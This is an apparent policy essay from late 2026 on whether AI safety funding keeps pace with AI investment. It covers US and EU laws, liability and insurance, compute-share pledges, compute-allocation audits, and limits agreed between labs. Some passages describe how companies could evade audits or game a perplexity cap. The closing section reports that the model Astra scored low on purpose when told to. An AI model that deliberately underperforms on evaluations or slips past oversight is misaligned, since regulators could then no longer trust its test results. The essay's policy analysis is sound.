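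They do suggest that a country's public spending on safety doesn't simply follow its AI wealth, since the richest developers are American. Some of the money governments spend on safety comes from private donors. The National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, of which Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million.

### Has funding kept up with AI investment?

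Coefficient Giving is the only large funder with consistent figures for all three of the latest years. The table compares its safety funding with OpenAI's spending on compute, using the company's figure for 2026 and assuming that spending tripled in each of the previous two years.

| Year | Coefficient's AI safety commitments | OpenAI's compute spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | About $5.6 billion | 3.0% |
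| 2025 | $351 million | About $17 billion | 2.1% |
| 2026 | Just over $1 billion | $50 billion | 2.0% |

On this measure, the ratio fell by about a third and then levelled off. If the bulletin's forecasts are right, total spending by funders as a group rose about 3.5-fold in 2026 from the corrected 2025 figure, slightly faster than OpenAI's compute spending, which tripled.

A broader measure of AI investment would probably give a more favourable result. Coefficient's commitments grew about sixfold in two years, while investment across the whole industry probably grew more slowly, because it includes companies such as Google and Meta that were already spending heavily in 2024. But the comparison with a leading developer is more relevant to whether safety funding is adequate, because the most capable models create the most serious dangers.

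Both ratios start very low. The $1.78 billion forecast for 2026 is about 0.006 percent of American GDP, while the optimal share in Jones's simulations averaged 8.1 percent.

### Does outside money add to company spending?

A company might spend less on safety if somebody else pays for it. In the simple model of a company protecting its own value, a developer worth $100 billion with a 10 percent chance of a ruinous accident spends $2.3 billion on safety and reduces the risk to 1 percent. If outside researchers first halve the initial risk to 5 percent, the company spends only $1.6 billion to reach the same 1 percent. The outside research therefore saves the company $0.7 billion without making the public safer.

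Donors do better in this model if they make safety work more effective. If their research doubles the effect of each dollar, the company's spending falls to $1.5 billion, but the remaining risk also falls, to 0.5 percent. Donors can also pay for protection against harm that a company would never have to pay for. Better detection of new diseases limits the damage to the public but doesn't much change the company's own losses, so the company has little reason to cut its safety budget.

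Real companies don't follow such a formula exactly, and nobody has measured how much they cut safety spending when donors give more. The timing doesn't suggest large cuts so far. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, long before the foundation made any safety grants. McAleese estimated that the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the smaller company Conjecture together cost about $32 million a year, less than a third of outside funding in 2024. That estimate probably left out a lot of compute. Anthropic's safety compute alone now probably costs more than $430 million a year, so company spending seems to have grown at least as fast as donations.

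Companies also can't easily replace some outside work. OpenAI acknowledges that AI companies have no particular advantage in many kinds of exploratory research, and a company can't provide an independent check on itself. But independence is harder to preserve when the money comes from the AI industry. The OpenAI Foundation gave $17.2 million to SecureBio, a nonprofit, for detecting outbreaks, while another part of SecureBio tests OpenAI's models. SecureBio keeps the two parts separate, and it published serious criticisms of one of those models while the grant was pending. The greater risk may be that companies will point to their owners' donations when governments ask them to accept expensive safeguards.

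## Laws and agreements that could make AI companies spend more on safety

As of the end of 2026, no law in California, New York or the European Union sets a minimum that an AI company must spend on safety. Their AI laws mostly require companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Some proposals would require much more, such as reserving a quarter of a company's computing power for safety or limiting how much it can use to make models more capable.

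### Do the conditions that reduced pollution hold for AI?

Sulphur dioxide and lead pollution fell when people could measure the harm, the victims had political power, cleaner methods were affordable, governments could enforce the rules, and polluters couldn't easily move elsewhere. AI meets some of these conditions better than others.

Some of the harm from AI can now be estimated in money. In the online proposal *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) estimates that a 2026 attack on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance caused about $3 billion to $6 billion in damage, and calls it arguably the most damaging AI attack so far. But while a blood test can show exposure to lead, no measurement can show how close a future model is to escaping human control. This is a little like the situation with sulphur dioxide in 1990, when people could see acid rain but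 didn't yet understand the larger danger.

The possible victims include millions of voters in the countries that build AI, and many of them are unhappy about AI. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. But they worry about different things, including jobs and electricity use, so political pressure may not produce laws about catastrophic risk. In September, the House of Representatives passed a bill on what data centres pay for power. By then, 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

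Leading companies can already afford filters and monitoring against misuse, but nobody yet knows which safety measures to spend money on for AI far more capable than people. This is a worse position than with carbon dioxide, because engineers know that burning less fuel would reduce emissions.

A rule requiring safety research should be easier to enforce than a limit on lead in petrol in one respect, because a regulator would have only about ten frontier developers to inspect. But compliance would be harder to check, because an inspector can test a refinery's petrol for lead but can't tell by walking through a data centre whether the chips are doing safety research.

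Whether companies can avoid a rule by moving depends on what the rule covers. A rule about models sold in Europe applies wherever the developer is based, much as petrol rules applied to all fuel sold in a country. An American limit on research wouldn't bind a Chinese developer, and no government can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

The conditions are therefore strongest for misuse and hacking and weakest for loss of control. Political pressure is more likely to make companies spend on cyber safeguards than on long-term alignment research.

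### What current laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act puts broader duties on developers of general-purpose AI, who can show that they comply by following its voluntary Code of Practice.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
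|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Models covered by the main safety rules | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Presumed to include those trained with more than 10^25 operations |
| Usual time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
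| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more |
| Rule on safety spending | None | None | "Appropriate" staff, money and computing, with no figure |

The European code comes closest to regulating spending. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise adequate resources to the people who manage the largest risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Because the code gives no figure, a regulator would have trouble proving that a safety team had too little computing power unless the company had plainly neglected the team.

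California's largest fine is $1 million, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes at its third-quarter revenue, so the fine gives it little reason to spend more on safety. A fine of three percent of a year's revenue at that rate would be about $2 billion. California's law may still influence a company through bad publicity, and it forbids false statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk. But each company writes its own framework and can limit its obligations under it by promising little.

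The threshold of 10^26 operations may also miss dangerous models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer operations than that. A developer with better methods could therefore build a more dangerous model that falls outside the definition. Europe's lower threshold is less likely to miss such models.

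### What Washington has done

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. The signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

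- Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls from outside.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

These steps cost money, but the accord sets no budgets and creates no legal requirements. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that its text says it may later make sense to turn the steps into law. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the companies that signed already followed several of the practices. The accord is therefore unlikely to change much at Anthropic or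 OpenAI. It could matter more at xAI, where the Future of Life Institute found no meaningful safety team, but only if someone holds xAI to it.

The government had already shown that it could impose much larger costs. In June, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with the Commerce Department's export controls. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. If the suspended models brought in a tenth of Anthropic's revenue, three weeks without them would cost about $380 million at the company's third-quarter revenue rate.

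A company facing losses like that has good reason to invest in safeguards, if it knows which ones would satisfy the government. Nolan reports that the administration imposed these restrictions with few rules and little transparency. Power companies knew in advance that each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted without a permit would cost them $2,000, so they could work out whether a scrubber was worth buying. An AI company can't make that calculation if officials decide case by case.

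The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House on 23 July, would provide clearer rules. Its sponsors drew it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Large developers would have to publish and follow safety frameworks, and the very largest would also have to hire licensed outside verifiers to assess them continually (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). An official at the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a company could no longer satisfy the law by promising very little. That official could also adjust the threshold of 10^26 operations.

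The bill has two main weaknesses as a way to raise safety spending. It sets no budget, and Congress might use a national standard to override stricter state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, and that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The sponsors of the July bill also want uniform rules rather than a patchwork of state regulations. Overriding state laws would remove few obligations at first, because the current laws are light, but it could prevent states from passing stronger ones. By mid-September the House had not voted on the bill.

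Large developers may also benefit from rules that their competitors can't afford to follow. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, observes that big American laboratories are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage. The sponsors of a bipartisan bill to set national AI rules address this problem by varying the requirements with a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). This protects small competitors from the cost of audits, but a small company can build a dangerous model too. Lawmakers could instead base the requirements on a model's capability and help poorer developers pay for the tests.

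### Lawsuits and insurance

Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that reducing AI's dangers requires legal liability and regulation, not promises. Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes other people, which gives the company a financial reason to prevent that harm even if no regulator tells it how.

Suppose an accident has a 10 percent chance of happening and would cost the public $50 billion but the company only $5 billion in lost sales. Suppose also that each extra billion dollars of safety spending removes about 63 percent of the remaining risk. In the earlier model of a company protecting its own value, the company spends nothing, because its expected loss is only $0.5 billion. If courts would make it pay for all the public's damage on top of its lost sales, it spends $1.7 billion and the risk falls to 1.8 percent. If they would make it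 pay for only a fifth, because victims often can't prove what caused their losses, it spends $0.4 billion and the risk falls only to 6.7 percent.

AI companies already face lawsuits over some harms to users. In August 2025, the parents of a California teenager, Adam Raine, sued OpenAI over his suicide, and the company introduced parental controls the next month. The family knew which product he had used and had records of his conversations, but the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease might never find out whether an AI model had helped the attacker, or which one.

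Liability also stops deterring a company when the harm exceeds what the company is worth, because it has nothing more to lose. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes, so that a company would pay for taking the risk while it still had the money. But a jury would have to estimate how likely an uncontrollable disaster had been, which experts dispute even with all the evidence.

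Compulsory insurance could make more money available, and insurers might charge careful developers less. But insurers set prices from past claims, and there have been no AI catastrophes. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from business policies.

Nuclear power suggests that insurance can cover only a small part of the damage from the largest accidents. American operators must insure each site for about $500 million, and reactor owners together cover roughly the next $16 billion. ptd puts the damage from the Chernobyl disaster at $700 billion, so the American scheme would cover little more than 2 percent of that amount. Insurance and lawsuits are therefore best suited to accidents that a company and its insurers could survive, while the largest dangers need rules that apply before anything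 goes wrong.

### Reserving a share for safety

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. If half of Anthropic's roughly $40 billion in annual compute spending goes to research, a third of that research spending would be about $6.7 billion. The 6 percent that Anthropic estimated in July would be about $1.2 billion.

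A company could meet the target by relabelling existing research as safety work. "Ethical use" is a broad category, and training a model to follow instructions could count as safety. A regulator could respond by excluding any work that also makes models more capable, since companies would probably do much of it anyway.

Nobody knows whether a third is the right amount. But in Gan's model, committing to a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research will work is only slightly worse than waiting to find out. This result doesn't hold if safety work also advances capability, which is another reason to define safety work strictly.

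ptd would instead make the requirement grow with the danger. Under this November 2026 proposal, companies would commit 25 percent of their compute to safety by the time a model scores 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and more as models improved further. The 25 percent is the midpoint of an estimate that nuclear plants often spend 20 to 30 percent of their capital costs on safety.

The score of 205 comes from comparing the Binance attack with Chernobyl. The strongest public model at the time of the attack, GPT-6 Astra, scored 169. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points, because a 5-point gain used to accompany a doubling in the length of the tasks models could complete. A model scoring 205, which is 36 points higher, would therefore be about 150 times as dangerous (7.2 doublings). Multiplying the attack's $3 billion to $6 billion in damage by 150 gives $450 billion to $900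 billion, a range that includes Chernobyl's $700 billion.

ptd acknowledges that this is heavily simplified. The damage from one attack depends on the target and its defences as well as on the best model available, and building a reactor is quite unlike training a model. Still, the proposal makes a company promise a definite amount before a definite level of danger, which OpenAI's 20 percent pledge did not.

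The promise might take effect too late. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150 on Epoch AI's scale, so the best score rose by 19 points in about 13 months. At that pace, models would reach 205 around the autumn of 2028 and 210 only three or four months later. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI will surpass top experts at nearly all mental work at about 210. Because early safety research is the most valuable in Gan's model, spending a lower share starting now might do more good than spending 25 percent in 2028.

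A company that made such a commitment alone would also have less compute for competing with its rivals. ptd would accept government pressure on all companies as an alternative, which would address this disadvantage against domestic rivals but not foreign ones.

### Auditing how companies use their compute

Dean and Larsen would limit capability research instead of setting a minimum for safety. The table shows their invented example of a company before and after it moves compute away from making models more capable.

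| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including customer use that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters and monitors against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The combined share for misuse safeguards and other research rises from 8 to 22 percent in the example, though the proposal sets no minimum for either. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, so the company could recover some of the cost of slowing down by selling more. A company could also give all of the freed compute to customers, which would still slow the growth of the danger but leave safety researchers with no more chips than before.

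To make the figures believable, people and AI systems would sort the company's logged computing jobs. Dean and Larsen count any work that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it hadn't counted as capability research. This would make it risky to hide a large project under another name. An outside auditor would also check the records.

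Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the framework that SB 53 already requires, because California can punish misreporting in it. They would later move the figures into financial disclosures, where false statements carry heavier penalties.

The audit's expected error is about 6 percent of total compute, so a company that reported using 15 percent for capability research might really be using 21 percent. That is still far below the 66 percent in the example.

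A company might also use chips the auditors don't know about for secret research. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) therefore argues that auditors must check how many chips a company has as well as what it does with them. Lifland also objects to rules that only delay large training runs, because researchers would keep finding better methods during the delay and the next permitted run could bring a sudden jump in capability.

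Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent limit from January 2027 would delay rapid AI self-improvement by a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking control, and would use the year to set up a stronger system. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they aren't very confident in any one detail.

The most serious objection to a limit that binds only American companies is that foreign competitors could catch up. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. This is probably true to some extent, but nobody knows how much Chinese progress depends on American models. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, a year's delay could erase the six- or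 seven-month lead that the top American companies have in cyber capabilities.

### Agreeing to slow down

Many people at AI companies want the companies to have the option of slowing down together. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Nolan, the signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet.

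This fits the racing models, in which companies may all prefer to stop together even though none will stop alone. International verification would address the worry about foreign rivals, but only if those rivals' governments took part. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Days later, Trump told reporters that he hadn't wanted to cooperate much "because we're leading", according to Rugaber and colleagues.

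OpenAI made a more specific proposal on 30 November. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. This would tie safety spending to capability, because a company that wanted a more powerful model would first have to pay for whatever work was needed to make it safe.

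Such a limit would affect the leading developers first. Smaller competitors could reach it while the leaders worked on their safeguards, so it would be hard to dismiss the plan as a way of protecting large companies. The leaders would accept the limit only if they trusted that nobody could overtake them by ignoring it. The companies would also need someone independent to decide whether safeguards are adequate, because each company has a financial interest in a lenient standard.

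OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. If it gave every correct word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. A better model gives the correct words higher probabilities and has a lower perplexity.

On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks such as breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text. A company could then stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

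Combining many tests, as Epoch AI's index does, would make it harder for companies to evade the limit with one kind of training. But the limit would reward companies for low scores, whereas they now have good reason to show off high ones, and Astra was able to score low on purpose when researchers told it to. Regulators would therefore need evidence besides test scores, such as audited records of compute, which Kaplan calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.
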